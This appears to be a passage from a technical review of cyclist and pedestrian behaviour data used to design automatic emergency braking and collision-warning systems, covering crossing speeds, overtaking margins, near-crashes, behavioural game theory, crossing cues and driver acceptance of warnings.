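An average speed is a poor description of someone who begins the crossing at a standstill. Fu and colleagues therefore divided a ride-out into two phases, constant acceleration followed by constant speed. If t is the time and the other letters are constants fitted to each rider, the distance covered is:

distance = a × t² + b × t + c, while the rider accelerates

distance = h × t + k, after that

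The phases must join smoothly, so the speed at the end of the first, 2 × a × t + b, has to equal the steady speed h. To fit the curves, reviewers marked up to six moments in each crossing: when the rider set off, entered the road, reached a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way across, and left the road. The researchers tried several ways of dividing these moments between the phases and kept the one that fitted best.

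Riders' speeds as they crossed support the two-phase model. They averaged 2.95 m/s a quarter of the way across, 3.77 m/s at the middle and 3.85 m/s at three-quarters. Only the first increase was statistically significant, so most of the acceleration was over by the middle of the road.

Fu and colleagues measured ride-out cyclists at 3.85 m/s, about a quarter slower than ride-through cyclists at 5.23 m/s, yet they conclude that the two groups end up about equally fast. They base this on a separate estimate of speed at the middle of the road, for which they multiplied each rider's average speed by the square root of 2 and obtained a mean of 4.95 m/s. The measured speeds are better evidence, because that factor is correct only for a rider who accelerates steadily from one kerb to the other, and these riders had mostly stopped accelerating by the middle.

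*Effectiveness of Automatic Emergency Braking for Protection of Pedestrians and Bicyclists* (Haus, 2021) also changes the meaning of these figures. It lists 4.0, 5.2 and 6.3 m/s as the speeds of riders who are a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way across at constant speed. In Fu and colleagues' paper, these are the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of ride-through speed and are unrelated to position on the road. A simulation built from the later table would have cyclists speeding up as they crossed, although they were supposed to be riding at a constant speed.

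The measured speeds show why a constant-speed prediction fails for a rider who is setting off. On a road 14 metres wide, a rider who starts from rest at the kerb and reaches 2.95 m/s after a quarter of the crossing has accelerated at about 1.2 m/s². Suppose this rider waits with the front wheel 2 metres from the side of a car's path and sets off when the car, travelling at 50 km/h, is 2 seconds away. When the car arrives, the rider has covered 2.4 metres, so the front wheel is 40 centimetres inside the path and the car hits it.

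To stop in time, the car must brake by a TTC of 1.07 seconds, as calculated earlier. At that point the rider has moved only half a metre and is travelling at 1.1 m/s. If the software assumes the rider will hold this speed, it predicts the wheel will still be 29 centimetres short of the car's path when the car gets there, and does not brake. It first predicts a collision at a TTC of 0.82 seconds, a quarter of a second too late.

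Using the average ride-out speed instead doesn't help. At 3.5 m/s, the rider would cover 7 metres in 2 seconds. A bicycle 1.8 metres long needs to travel only 5.6 metres to clear the far side of the car's path, so the software would predict that the rider will get across safely before the car arrives. The other assumption leaves the rider at the kerb, so neither predicts their actual position, which is in front of the car.

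A system that modelled riders as continuing to accelerate would predict the collision almost as soon as the bicycle moved. But it would make the same prediction for a rider who rolls half a metre forward to see past a parked car and then stops. Early in the movement, the system could not distinguish the two riders by speed and position, so it would need other evidence, such as a turn of the head or the first push on the pedals. The two-phase model reduces missed interventions, but without such evidence it probably increases false alarms.

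### Overtaking

Unlike crossing cyclists, who enter the car's path from the side, cyclists riding ahead may already be close to it. In *Drivers Overtaking Bicyclists*, Feng, Bao and colleagues (2018) examined 4,789 overtakings from another naturalistic study, which recorded drivers from the Ann Arbor, Michigan, area between 2012 and 2015. About 140 of the study's vehicles had cameras and detailed sensors. A Mobileye camera system detected the cyclists, and reviewers then checked 7,375 video clips to find the genuine overtakings.

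The car had no sideways-facing sensor to measure the gap to the cyclist, so the researchers measured how far the car's left edge crossed the left lane marking. On roads with a solid centre line and no bike lane, the median driver went 75 centimetres over the line when the oncoming lane was clear and 13 centimetres over when there was oncoming traffic. Where there was a bike lane or paved shoulder, the median driver barely crossed the line when the oncoming lane was clear and stayed 23 centimetres inside it with oncoming traffic.

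A cyclist's lateral position, as recorded from a car, therefore depends partly on the driver, and it changes with the road and the traffic. Feng and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary cyclist of typical width who rides in the middle of a bike lane 1.5 metres wide. On roads with a solid centre line, 47 per cent of the drivers who met oncoming traffic would have passed this cyclist at less than 1.5 metres, compared with 22 per cent of those who did not. A pre-collision system that treated any distance under 1.5 metres as abnormal would flag almost half of the first group, even though none of those drivers hit anyone.

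The driver's behaviour also matters. In 7.8 per cent of the overtakings in which it was visible, the driver had been using a phone or was otherwise distracted in the last five seconds. On roads with a solid centre line and a bike lane, drivers who were texting or otherwise handling a phone moved out less than attentive ones. They may have noticed the cyclist late, but an observational study can't establish the cause. A system that monitors only the road can't distinguish such a driver from an attentive one who has chosen to pass close by, although the distracted driver needs a warning much more.

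None of the 4,789 overtakings ended in a crash. If they were independent of each other, the true crash rate could still be as high as about one in 1,600, at 95 per cent confidence. The selection may also have left out the worst case, a car running straight into the back of a bicycle, because a car had to pass the cyclist on the left to count as overtaking.

### Near-crashes

To study more dangerous encounters, Haus used SHRP 2, a large naturalistic driving study in the United States. A search for events involving cyclists returned 65. Haus excluded three without video and one in which the recording car was only a witness, then analysed the remaining 61, which comprised three crashes and 58 near-crashes. A near-crash is an event in which the driver or the cyclist had to make a rapid evasive manoeuvre.

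In 54 per cent of the events, a cyclist rode straight across in front of a car that was also going straight. On average, the cyclist was visible to the forward camera for 2.2 seconds before the closest approach, and was visible on the road for 1.8 seconds. But in 51 per cent of the events, the cyclist had been visible on the road for less than one second, and in 31 per cent the cyclist had been visible, on or off the road, for less than one second.

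Haus assumes that AEB needs one second. With the braking assumed earlier, a car can stop in that time only from 46 km/h or less. The comparison still shows that a system could gain time by tracking cyclists on the pavement. A system that reacts only to cyclists on the road would have one second in 49 per cent of the events, while one that also tracks them beforehand would have it in 69 per cent. However, the second system must also judge people who have not yet entered the road, many of whom will wait.

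Some of the short times result from the camera's 67-degree field of view, which covered about 34 degrees on each side. When a car and a cyclist are on a steady collision course, the cyclist stays at the same angle from the car until impact. For a rider crossing at right angles at 19 km/h, that angle is more than 34 degrees whenever the car is travelling at less than 28 km/h. The rider then stays out of the picture until the last moment, however long the driver has been able to see them. With the 120-degree camera of the Indianapolis study, this happens only when the car is travelling at less than about 11 km/h.

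In another event that Haus describes, a large stopped truck hid a cyclist for about 1.5 seconds, so a wider view would not have helped. The cyclist reappeared 1.1 seconds before the closest approach. At 50 km/h, a car would have had only about 0.03 seconds to identify the cyclist and decide to brake. Software that retained the cyclist's track from before the truck blocked the view would have had much longer, but many systems at the time did not track objects that were hidden for that long.

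The drivers braked gently. The median driver's hardest deceleration was 0.25 g, or about 2.5 m/s², half the minimum that UN Regulation 152 requires of AEB. None came near the 0.8 g that Haus expects of such a system. Some drivers may have reacted too late to brake hard, while others probably had no need to. If false alarms are counted by outcome alone, with the driver's own reaction taken into account, only three of the 61 events required emergency braking. An engineer who treated all 61 as situations that call for braking would build a system that brakes much more readily.

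### How rare collisions are

These studies had little chance of recording a collision, judging by larger collections of dashboard video. *Baseline vulnerable road user injury risk* (Campolettano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2024), from a project by the automated-vehicle developer Waymo and the camera company Nexar, reports 335 collisions in 500 million miles of driving in dense American cities. This is one every 1.5 million miles, counting pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists together. At that rate, the whole 110-car study would contain about one collision, which might not involve a cyclist. The expected number is probably lower, since the Indianapolis drivers also used motorways and country roads.

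The 110-car recordings can therefore show what harmless encounters look like, but not how dangerous ones begin. They come from drivers in one metropolitan area, and the overtaking data come mainly from a medium-sized university city, so cyclists' normal positions may differ in places with other lane widths and cycling habits. They are also well over a decade old.

The newer collections fill part of the gap. The 335 collisions happened in six cities (Waymo, 2024) and have mainly been used so far to estimate how often people are hit and how badly they are injured. In a separate study for New York City, Campolettano, Scanlon and Kusano compared collisions from more than 100 million miles of dashboard video with police records to find out whether the cameras capture the minor collisions that police data often miss. Neither use requires a second-by-second description of approaching and setting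 off like the one Fu and colleagues attempted, although video of real collisions could support one.

Recordings of e-bikes and e-scooters from ordinary cars are scarcer. Waymo has studied how scooters and onewheels move. Alazemi, Fadhloun and colleagues (*Towards Building a Naturalistic Cycling Dataset Capturing Bicycle/Car Interactions*, 2023) extracted cycling data from video that the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute had recorded with Spin, an e-scooter rental company. They note that the usual method of collecting naturalistic data from vehicles does not work for bicycles.

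The change in vehicles matters for any system that treats unusual behaviour as dangerous. Many American e-bikes assist the rider up to 20 mph (8.9 m/s). Three-quarters of the cyclists Fu and colleagues measured along the road rode at 6.9 m/s or less, so a system using a map of normal cycling from 2012 might class a routine e-bike commute as abnormal.

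## What riders and walkers signal before they cross

Signals such as a turned head or a push on the pedals may show who is about to cross when position and speed do not. These signals help a pre-collision system only if people who cross give them more often than people who wait, and give them before the car has to brake.

### Recordings from a junction in Gothenburg

The most detailed evidence on cyclists comes from one junction without traffic lights in Gothenburg, Sweden. In *How do cyclists interact with motorized vehicles at unsignalized intersections?*, Mohammadi, Bianchi Piccinini and Dozza (2023) used a roadside sensor to track everyone who passed between 6 a.m. and 6 p.m. for 14 days in June 2019. They found 105 encounters between one car and one bicycle with nobody else around. Swedish rules require the car to give way there, but the car went first in 35 per cent of the encounters.

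Two analysts watched the video and noted whether each rider pedalled, looked at the car or gestured between 12 and 8 metres before the point where the paths crossed. The stretch ends at 8 metres because riders usually began to brake or speed up at about that distance. At their average speed of 4 m/s, they were then two seconds from the crossing point and had room to stop comfortably. A car at 50 km/h would not have to start braking until about a second later, so riders who behaved like this would reveal their choice in time. But the cars at this junction averaged only 12 km/h, and riders may behave differently in front of faster traffic.

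The researchers then fitted a logistic model, which multiplies each piece of evidence by a coefficient, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability:

probability that the car goes first = e^sum ÷ (1 + e^sum)

| Evidence | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Constant | −4.35 |
| Car's speed when the rider could first see it | 9.42 |
| Rider's speed when the driver could first see them | −4.78 |
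| Difference in time to arrival (positive if the car is earlier) | 5.58 |
| Rider not pedalling | 1.14 |
| Rider looking at the car | −1.41 |

The researchers measured the difference in time to arrival when the car and the bicycle were each 15 metres from the junction. The odds that the car would go first roughly tripled when the rider stopped pedalling, and fell to about a quarter of their previous level when the rider looked at the car.

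Mohammadi and colleagues describe the speed coefficients as changes per unit, but the units cannot be metres per second, because the formula would then make it practically certain that the car goes first in an average encounter. The coefficients make sense if the researchers rescaled each measurement to run from 0 at its lowest recorded value to 1 at its highest. If so, the car has a 58 per cent chance of going first in an average encounter with a rider who is pedalling and not looking at it. The chance rises to 81 per cent if the rider stops pedalling, and falls to 25 per cent if the rider keeps pedalling and looks at the car. All three figures are somewhat too high for the real junction, because the researchers balanced the data so that cars went first in half the cases.

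The rescaling also affects how the cues compare with timing. Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that speed and timing matter more than what the rider does with their head and legs. That holds across the full range of recorded values, which for timing spanned more than 11 seconds. But if the rescaling is as described, stopping pedalling shifts the odds as much as the car arriving 2.3 seconds earlier, which is a large difference between two ordinary encounters.

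The meaning of a look is less clear. Mohammadi and colleagues first interpret it as a demand for the right of way, which agrees with the coefficient, but then say that riders who stop pedalling and look at the car give clear signs that they are considering yielding. Both may be true of different riders, but a system must distinguish between them.

### How accurate the model is

The model was right in 113 of 136 cases, or 83 per cent. Of the 136 cases, 105 were real encounters. The car went first in only about 37 of these, so the researchers added 31 artificial cases of that kind, made by blending similar real ones, to balance the two outcomes. For each case, they fitted the model to all the others and then tested it on that case. When the test case was a real encounter in which the car went first, the fitting data could still include artificial cases derived from it. The model would therefore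 probably be less accurate for new riders, even at the same junction.

Always predicting that the cyclist would go first would have been right in 65 per cent of the real encounters. Mohammadi and colleagues report accuracy only for the complete model, so readers cannot tell how much pedalling and looking add to speed and timing. Both cues were only just statistically significant, with p-values of about 0.04. Those values were calculated as if the artificial cases were independent observations, and with 105 cases the evidence would be weaker.

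A car would also have to detect the cues. The two analysts agreed closely on pedalling and somewhat less closely on head movement, but they could replay the video. Mohammadi and colleagues acknowledge that car sensors have difficulty detecting pedalling, and suggest that the bicycle could transmit it by radio. That would help only with bicycles that carry the equipment.

### The same junction in a simulator

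For a controlled comparison, the same researchers built a virtual copy of the junction. In *Understanding the interaction between cyclists and motorized vehicles at unsignalized intersections*, Mohammadi, Bianchi Piccinini and Dozza (2024) put volunteers on a stationary bicycle with a virtual-reality headset and told them they would meet a driverless car with tinted windows. Across trials, the researchers varied how long before the car the rider would reach the crossing point at their starting speeds (1.2, 2.5 or 3.5 seconds) and how far away the car was when it emerged from behind a parked truck (22 or 27 metres). Twenty-five people took part in the main experiment, but because of motion sickness they completed an average of only 8 of the 12 planned crossings.

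The researchers varied timing and visibility, but only timing affected who went first. Riders who were due earlier crossed ahead of the car more often. In the model, each extra second multiplied the odds of this by about 15, although the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 1.6 to 129. Better visibility made riders brake earlier but did not significantly change whether they crossed first.

Mohammadi (2023), in *Computational interaction models for automated vehicles and cyclists*, reported from an earlier analysis of the experiment that only timing mattered. The published analysis also found effects for pedalling and looking, but the researchers measured both later than they had at the roadside. They recorded whether the rider was pedalling on reaching the edge of the junction, and how long the rider looked at the car from there to the crossing point. Riders who looked for longer were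 more likely to yield. But a rider who stops to let a car pass has more time to look in that stretch, so the long look may be a result of yielding, which would make it of little use for predicting whether a rider will yield.

The order of the riders' actions is more useful. In nearly all conditions, they stopped pedalling, then braked, then turned their heads at least 15 degrees towards the car. They looked before braking only when the car was due 1.2 seconds after them. Stopping pedalling was the earliest sign, and because a coasting bicycle loses little speed, a system that detected pedalling would register the change slightly sooner than one that measured only speed. However, some riders also stopped pedalling when no car was coming. Coasting towards a junction may be just a habit, and a system that treated it as a sign that the rider would wait would sometimes fail to brake for a rider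 who then crossed.

### Why the road and the simulator disagree

In both the roadside study and the simulator study, the earlier a rider was relative to the car, the more likely the rider was to go first. Mohammadi and colleagues write that timing worked differently in the two studies, because riders on the road went first more often when the difference in time to arrival was low. They see a disagreement because the sign of that difference changes between the studies. A positive value means that the car is earlier in the roadside study, but that the bicycle is earlier in the simulator.

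The real disagreement is about how often riders went first:

| | Who was due first | Cyclist went first |
|---|---|---|
| Roadside recordings | The car, by 1.9 seconds on average | 65% |
| Simulator | The cyclist, by 1.2 to 3.5 seconds | 27% |

Much of this gap probably comes from how the cars behaved. On the road, a rider could go first because the driver had slowed down. In the simulator trials analysed, the car never gave way, so a rider could go first only by crossing in front of a moving car. The roadside model therefore predicts the outcome of the rider's and driver's decisions, which can differ from what the rider intended. For example, a rider who meant to wait but crossed because the driver gave way counts as having gone first.

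The simulated car also had no visible driver. In the questionnaire, 28 per cent of participants said the lack of eye contact or communication had made them more cautious. The car was faster as well, at 25 km/h when it came into view. Artificial braking and steering may have added to the caution, since 44 per cent of participants wanted them improved. Riders may also have learned to expect that cars would not stop, after meeting several that did not. The researchers checked for learning by comparing groups of five and four riders, which is too few to rule it out. However, the order of the trials had no significant effect in the full model.

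The roadside results are the better guide for driver assistance, since the car has a driver. Neither study closely matches the situation with automated vehicles. *Cyclists and Automated Vehicles’ Interactions* (Zhao, Hoogendoorn and Farah, 2026), a review of 89 papers, concludes that findings about cyclists and human drivers apply only partly to automated vehicles, because cyclists trust these vehicles differently and the vehicles move differently.

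### The encounter as a game

Game theory studies choices whose results depend on what someone else chooses. At a junction, the rider and the driver can each go or yield, and each combination gives both of them a payoff, a number that represents time saved, danger and whatever else matters to them. *Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (2018) gives 20 points to a cyclist who rides over a zebra crossing in front of a yielding vehicle, and 15 to one who gets off and walks across. If the vehicle keeps going while the cyclist rides across, a human driver gets −200 and an automated vehicle −300.

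Conventional game theory looks for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices that neither side would want to change alone, and a game may have more than one. *Expectation vs. Reality* (2024) describes a game between a pedestrian and a vehicle. In one equilibrium, the vehicle keeps its speed and the pedestrian waits. With some payoffs there is another, in which the vehicle slows with probability 3/4 and the pedestrian crosses with probability 1/2. If they choose independently in this second equilibrium, neither gives way in one encounter out of eight.

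People do not calculate so exactly. Mohammadi (2025), in *Computational models for safe interactions between automated vehicles and cyclists*, therefore also used behavioural game theory, in which a better payoff makes a choice more likely without making it certain. The payoffs in these models depend on the speeds of the car and the bicycle and on the difference in time to arrival. The rider's choice follows this rule:

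probability of crossing = e^(λ × payoff for crossing) ÷ (e^(λ × payoff for crossing) + e^(λ × payoff for yielding))

The number λ measures how consistently people choose the better option. At zero they choose at random, and at very high values they always take the higher payoff. The rider's payoff for crossing is an average over the driver's possible actions, weighted by their probabilities. The driver's probabilities depend on the rider's in the same way, so the solution is a pair of probabilities in which each follows from the other.

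Suppose, using invented payoffs, that crossing is worth 2 points if the car yields and −10 if it does not, waiting is worth 0, and λ is 0.5. A rider who thinks the car has a 50 per cent chance of yielding expects −4 points from crossing, and crosses with a probability of 12 per cent. If the car slows and the rider raises that estimate to 95 per cent, the expected value of crossing rises to 1.4 points and the probability of crossing to 67 per cent.

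Mohammadi, Kalantari and colleagues (2025), in *Cyclists’ interactions with professional and non-professional drivers*, tested such models on recordings of 156 encounters at the Gothenburg junction, including some with taxis and trucks. The behavioural models predicted the riders' decisions better than logistic models did, and Mohammadi reports that the difference in time to arrival alone was enough for them to predict reliably. *Driver Pedestrian Interactions at Unsignalized Crossings* provides similar evidence for pedestrians, from an experiment in which 32 pairs of people met in linked driving and pedestrian simulators. Their behaviour varied widely and did not follow the Nash equilibrium, and a behavioural model fitted it better.

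Yielding also depends on who is driving. Taxi and truck drivers gave way less often than ordinary drivers and approached faster. Mohammadi and Dozza (2023), in *How do expert and non-expert drivers interact with cyclists at unsignalized intersections?*, had already found that cyclists yielded more often to taxis and heavy vehicles than to passenger cars. A predictor trained on passenger cars could therefore overestimate how many riders will cross in front of a taxi, and trigger braking for some who were going to wait. In a driving-simulator study that Mohammadi summarizes, drivers who looked at the cyclist earlier were more likely to yield.

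### Braking changes what the rider does

If the rider's choice depends on what the car does, a system that brakes alters the behaviour it is meant to predict. With the invented payoffs above, 12 of 100 riders cross and 88 wait if the car keeps its speed. If the car slows for all of them, and each takes this as a sign that it will yield, 67 cross. The recordings would then show 67 riders in the road and 33 apparent false alarms, even though 88 riders would have waited without the braking.

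The opposite error, wrongly predicting that a rider will wait, can also be self-fulfilling. If the car keeps its speed because of the prediction, the rider has good reason to wait. The prediction then looks correct even if the rider had meant to cross and had the right of way. A predictor trained on recordings of such encounters learns how riders respond to the way those drivers behaved, and its forecasts may become less accurate once it controls a car that behaves differently.

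How much this matters depends on when the braking starts. A rider at a kerb presumably needs a second or more to notice that a car is slowing and act on it, as the one rider in Berge and colleagues' demonstration did behind a braking car. Last-moment AEB therefore has little time to influence the rider's decision, while an automated vehicle that starts slowing several seconds ahead has enough.

Gentle early braking, which gives the software more time to detect whether a cyclist is stopping, is therefore riskier than the earlier calculation suggests. A rider who was slowing may take the braking as an offer to yield and start pedalling again, just as the software predicts that the rider will wait and releases the brakes. To avoid this, software that has slowed the car for a rider would have to keep its speed down until the rider has crossed or clearly stopped.

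Some evidence indicates that riders' early behaviour is less flexible than the game implies. In the Gothenburg simulator, they stopped pedalling, braked and looked in the same order whether or not the car yielded. They may go through this routine first and respond to the car only in the last few metres. The thesis models cannot test this, because each predicts the outcome from a single moment. Mohammadi acknowledges this limitation and suggests that a model that continuously updates its prediction may be needed.

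### What pedestrians do four seconds ahead

In the Toronto recordings that Vinkestijn and You analysed, pedestrians' heads revealed more about their plans than their movement towards the road did:

| Four seconds before the event | People who crossed | People who did not |
|---|---|---|
| Head turned to the road | 73% | 37% |
| Standing still | 34% | 64% |
| Moving towards the road | 38% | 30% |

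A turned head was about twice as common among people who went on to cross as among those who did not. Suppose, for illustration, that one in five pedestrians near the road is going to cross. The share is then 33 per cent among those with their heads turned to the road and 10 per cent among the others. This difference is useful to an automated vehicle that can slow slightly. But if a car braked for every turned head, two times out of three it would brake for someone who did not cross, and many of those who do cross have plenty of room.

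People who stayed on the pavement were almost twice as likely to be standing still as those who crossed, even though a person waiting at the kerb looks about to cross. Where they stand and what surrounds them may help to explain this. Vinkestijn and You found that the two groups also differed at this range in whether the car had a red light and whether other people were crossing, and their prediction model takes in the scene as well as the person.

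They also cite research showing that, at crosswalks without signals, more than 90 per cent of pedestrians look at the approaching car before they cross. The few who step out without looking are probably the least aware of the car and the most in need of its brakes, so it would be dangerous to conclude that someone who has not looked will stay put. In the Toronto recordings, 27 per cent of those who crossed did not have their heads turned to the road four seconds before.

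Distance is another obstacle. A head turn is most useful when the car is still far away, which is also when a camera is least likely to detect it. A car at 50 km/h covers 56 metres in four seconds, and a pedestrian that far away can be so small in the image that software fails to detect their pose.

### Arms and legs

The recordings from the 110-car study in Indianapolis also show how people move their limbs. Sherony, Tian and colleagues analyzed this movement in *Pedestrian/Bicyclist Limb Motion Analysis from 110-Car TASI Video Data* to decide whether the dummies in AEB tests need moving arms and legs. They drew 832 clips at random from about 5,000 potential conflicts, choosing only people close enough for their limbs to be visible, and counted arm swings and pedal turns.

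Of 221 pedestrians who were crossing, 99 (45 per cent) did not swing their arms, so a detector that relied on swinging arms to recognize pedestrians would have trouble with almost half of them. Of 161 crossing cyclists, 134 (83 per cent) pedalled. The rest crossed without pedalling, so a rider who is coasting may still be about to cross.

Pedestrians who swung their arms swung them faster when crossing than when walking along the road. An earlier analysis of the same recordings found a matching difference in their steps, with 1.98 per second for crossing and 1.71 for walking beside the road. At those rates, a camera would need to record for nearly four seconds to capture one extra step. Sherony and colleagues timed the crossing pedestrians from the moment they entered the road, so there is no evidence that the quicker pace begins on the pavement.

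### Arm signals, shoulder checks and misleading signs

Arm signals were almost useless for predicting what cyclists would do at the Gothenburg junction, although a deliberate signal should be the clearest sign of a rider's intent. Riders raised a hand in 3 of the 105 encounters, each time after the point at which they had to decide. Mohammadi and colleagues took all three as thanks to a driver who had let the rider go first. The same gesture could also have invited the driver to go ahead, so a system that recognized a raised hand would have to use the rest of the scene to work out which was meant.

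These riders were going straight on, so the recordings provide no evidence about signals before a turn. A shoulder check, a glance behind before turning or moving out, matters most to a car that is about to overtake. The evidence on shoulder checks is indirect and comes from people watching videos. Mohammadi and colleagues describe an experiment by Westerhuis and De Waard (2017), who paused videos of cyclists and asked viewers which way each rider would go. Head movement and speed were important for predicting the rider's direction. In a similar study by Hemeren and colleagues (2014), viewers used speed, head turns and whether the rider was leaning or upright to judge if the rider would turn left or go straight on.

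Such experiments show which cues people use, but not how often riders look over their shoulder and then keep riding straight. A cyclist may glance back simply because they have heard a car. If that is common, a system that braked at every shoulder check would slow the car behind many riders who didn't intend to turn.

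## When drivers judge a warning or braking unjustified

Even when a pre-collision system reads a cyclist's intention correctly, the driver may already be dealing with the danger and find the warning unjustified. To avoid such perceived false alarms, the system must predict what both the driver and the cyclist will do.

### The comfort zone

In *Modelling discomfort*, Boda, Dozza and colleagues (2020) use a theory by the traffic psychologist Heikki Summala to explain the comfort zone, in which a driver feels no discomfort. Drivers steer and change speed to keep their discomfort low, so they brake or steer when a hazard pushes them towards the edge of the zone.

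Boda and colleagues measured discomfort in 91 drivers, 47 in a simulator and 44 on a test track, but excluded ten who felt sick or failed to follow the instructions. The drivers crossed a junction at 30 or 50 km/h as a cyclist came from the right at 10 or 20 km/h. The cyclist either cleared the junction before the car, reached it after the car, or was on course to be hit. After each run, the drivers rated their discomfort from 1 (none) to 7 (maximum). They tended to give higher ratings when the cyclist came into view with less time left before the car reached the junction.

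A model based on that time alone predicted the exact rating in 40 to 50 per cent of runs, compared with 14 per cent for random guessing, and came within one step of it in 80 to 85 per cent. However, the researchers always fitted the model to some of each driver's ratings before predicting the rest, so a car would first need ratings from its driver. No driver in the experiment received a warning, so the idea that drivers accept warnings when they feel discomfort remains a hypothesis.

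Recordings from real roads show how much margin drivers choose to leave, which is another measure of their comfort. Dozza, Schindler and colleagues recorded 145 cars and trucks overtaking an instrumented bicycle in Sweden. Oncoming traffic affected the manoeuvre most, and speed had no significant effect on the margins. Kovaceva, Nero and colleagues, however, found larger margins at higher speeds, and smaller ones during the pass when another vehicle was approaching. Mastrandrea (2019), in *Understanding driver planning behaviour when overtaking a bicyclist*, reports that drivers also start planning later in oncoming traffic, at a shorter time-to-collision (TTC) with the cyclist.

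Drivers who leave a cyclist less room when a car is coming may have no more room to give, so the smaller gap doesn't show that they are comfortable with it. Rasch, Moll and colleagues (2021), in *Drivers’ and cyclists’ safety perceptions in overtaking maneuvers*, measured how safe drivers felt on a Swedish test track. Drivers felt less safe the sooner they would meet the oncoming vehicle, according to the summary of the results in *A Data-Driven Autonomous Driving System for Overtaking Bicyclists* (Lin, Bao and colleagues, 2024). Engineers who calibrated a warning only on the room drivers leave would therefore treat some uncomfortable passes as normal driving.

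### Predicting whether the driver will brake or steer

Rasch and Dozza tried to predict what a driver approaching a cyclist from behind would do next. Their 18 participants worked for the safety-equipment suppliers Autoliv and Veoneer, though none developed safety systems. They drove at 70 km/h on an airfield towards a robot cyclist travelling at 20 km/h, while a robot car came the other way at up to 40 km/h. The robot car was 7 or 10 seconds away when the participant was 2 seconds from the cyclist. Drivers steered out and passed the cyclist before the robot car got there in 41 runs, and braked to let the car go by first in the other 27.

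The model is of the same logistic type as the one fitted to the Gothenburg encounters. It has one part for braking and one for steering, and each turns a sum of this form into a probability:

sum = constant + b₁ × distance to the cyclist + b₂ × distance to the oncoming car + b₃ × sideways distance between cyclist and oncoming car + adjustment for the individual driver

Rasch and Dozza left the car's speed out of their model because a driver who has begun to brake is already going slower, so including speed would mean predicting the driver's reaction from the reaction itself.

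The model predicts whichever action has the higher probability. It was wrong on one of the 68 runs used to fit it (an accuracy of 0.99). When Rasch and Dozza held out some of the data and fitted the model to the rest, it was wrong seven times (0.90), whether they held out whole drivers or single runs. Including a driver's other runs in the fitting data therefore apparently didn't help. Always predicting that the driver would steer out first would have given an accuracy of 0.60. Rasch and Dozza still recommend adapting warnings to individuals, because adjusting the model for each driver improved its fit to the original data.

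The accuracy of 0.90 probably overstates how well the model forecasts, because Rasch and Dozza compared the two probabilities at the moment the driver steered out to pass. By then, a driver who had chosen to brake had slowed down and usually let the oncoming car go by, so the distances already reflected the choice. Better evidence for an early warning is that, averaged over the runs, both parts of the model made confident predictions well before a TTC of 1.7 seconds, the latest warning time that European consumer tests rewarded.

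### Holding a warning back

At these speeds, a warning at a TTC of 1.7 seconds comes too late for most drivers to avoid the cyclist by braking. Even a driver who reacts in one second and brakes at 8 m/s² needs a warning at 1.87 seconds. A warning at 3 seconds would leave enough time, but it would also sound for attentive drivers who were about to steer out.

Rasch and Dozza propose comparing the driver's actions with the model's predictions throughout the approach. When the model gives a high probability of braking, the system stays silent if the driver brakes and warns if the driver continues at the same speed. The warning can come early because most attentive drivers would have acted by then.

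This requires the car to detect oncoming traffic from far away. When the model first gave a probability of at least 0.9, the oncoming car was on average at least 260 metres away for braking and 380 metres away for steering. The simulated sensors that Betschinske and Peters used for their simple automatic emergency braking (AEB) reached only 200 metres. Rasch and Dozza suggest that radio links between vehicles could make up for limited sensor range.

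The scheme also assumes that the expected action is safe. The model uses the cyclist's position but not their intention, so a driver who steers out as predicted would get no warning even if the cyclist was about to turn across the car's path. AEB would therefore have to keep a separate trigger that doesn't depend on whether the driver is behaving as expected.

In all seven errors on held-out data, the model predicted braking but the driver steered out, with less time than average before meeting the oncoming car. In the most extreme case, the oncoming car was 2.6 seconds away when the driver began to move back into the lane; the average was 5.8 seconds. Rasch and Dozza think these drivers were near or beyond the edge of their comfort zone and would probably have accepted a warning. But the experiment included no warnings, and people who choose to squeeze through may be comfortable doing so.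 If so, they would consider the warning a false alarm, and a system that adapted to them would stop warning the drivers who take the greatest risks.

### Whether the driver has seen the cyclist

A camera that follows the driver's eyes can give more direct evidence of attention, and could pick out drivers who are texting.

For *Modeling vehicle-cyclists' interactions to support automated driving and advanced driving assistance systems*, Mohammadi, Bruneau and Dozza (2026) recorded drivers' eye movements in a Toyota simulator in Brussels, using a copy of the Gothenburg junction. The experiment is also part of Mohammadi's thesis. The car was always due to reach the crossing point first, by 0.5, 1.0 or 1.5 seconds. A parked truck hid the cyclist until the cyclist was 22 or 27 metres from that point. At the cyclist's initial speed of 15 km/h, the extra five metres gave the driver 1.2 more seconds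 to notice them.

Drivers were more likely to give way when the cyclist came into view further from the crossing point and when the two would reach it closer together in time. They also gave way more often if they were driving slowly or looked at the cyclist early. None of the measurements reliably predicted how far from the junction drivers began to brake. This is a problem for any system that withholds a warning until the driver fails to act, because it has to predict when an attentive driver would have started braking.

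Mohammadi and colleagues suggest a visual or audible cue for drivers who look late or not at all. Cancelling the warning for every driver who has looked would be riskier, since a driver can see a cyclist but misjudge the timing and carry on. A safer design would use eye tracking to warn inattentive drivers earlier and leave the latest warning time unchanged for everyone else.

Only 25 of the 58 volunteers finished, because the other 33 felt motion sick. All 25 cycled at least once a week, so they may have been more considerate towards cyclists than the average driver. The researchers had also told them that a cyclist would come from the left. Even so, the eye tracker recorded an average of only 0.9 looks at the cyclist per crossing, so in some crossings it recorded none. Drivers who aren't expecting a cyclist may miss more cyclists.

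### Trust after repeated false alarms

In *Exploring the Relationship between False Alarms and Driver Acceptance*, Large, Harvey and colleagues had 24 people drive along a simulated high street at about 40 km/h. During each five-minute drive, five pedestrians walked up to the road as if to cross, and the system warned the driver about all five. Some then crossed, while others stopped at the kerb, so every false alarm came from a misread intention. The researchers made 20 per cent of warnings false at a TTC of 2 seconds, 40 per cent at 3 seconds, 60 per cent at 4 seconds and 80 per cent at 5 seconds, to imitate the lower reliability of earlier predictions.

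Drivers trusted the system most when it warned them 3 or 4 seconds ahead, even though about half of those warnings were false. They trusted it least at 2 seconds, when most warnings were correct. Large and colleagues attribute this low trust to how little time the 2-second warnings left drivers to respond. Drivers also said they would be most likely to use the system with the 4-second warnings. Annoyance ratings did not differ significantly between the settings.

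The experiment cannot separate the effect of false alarms from that of warning timing, because the two always changed together. Drivers may have disliked false alarms but disliked late warnings even more. They could see a reason for every warning, since someone was walking up to the kerb. False alarms with no visible cause, such as those from a sensor error, might damage trust much more.

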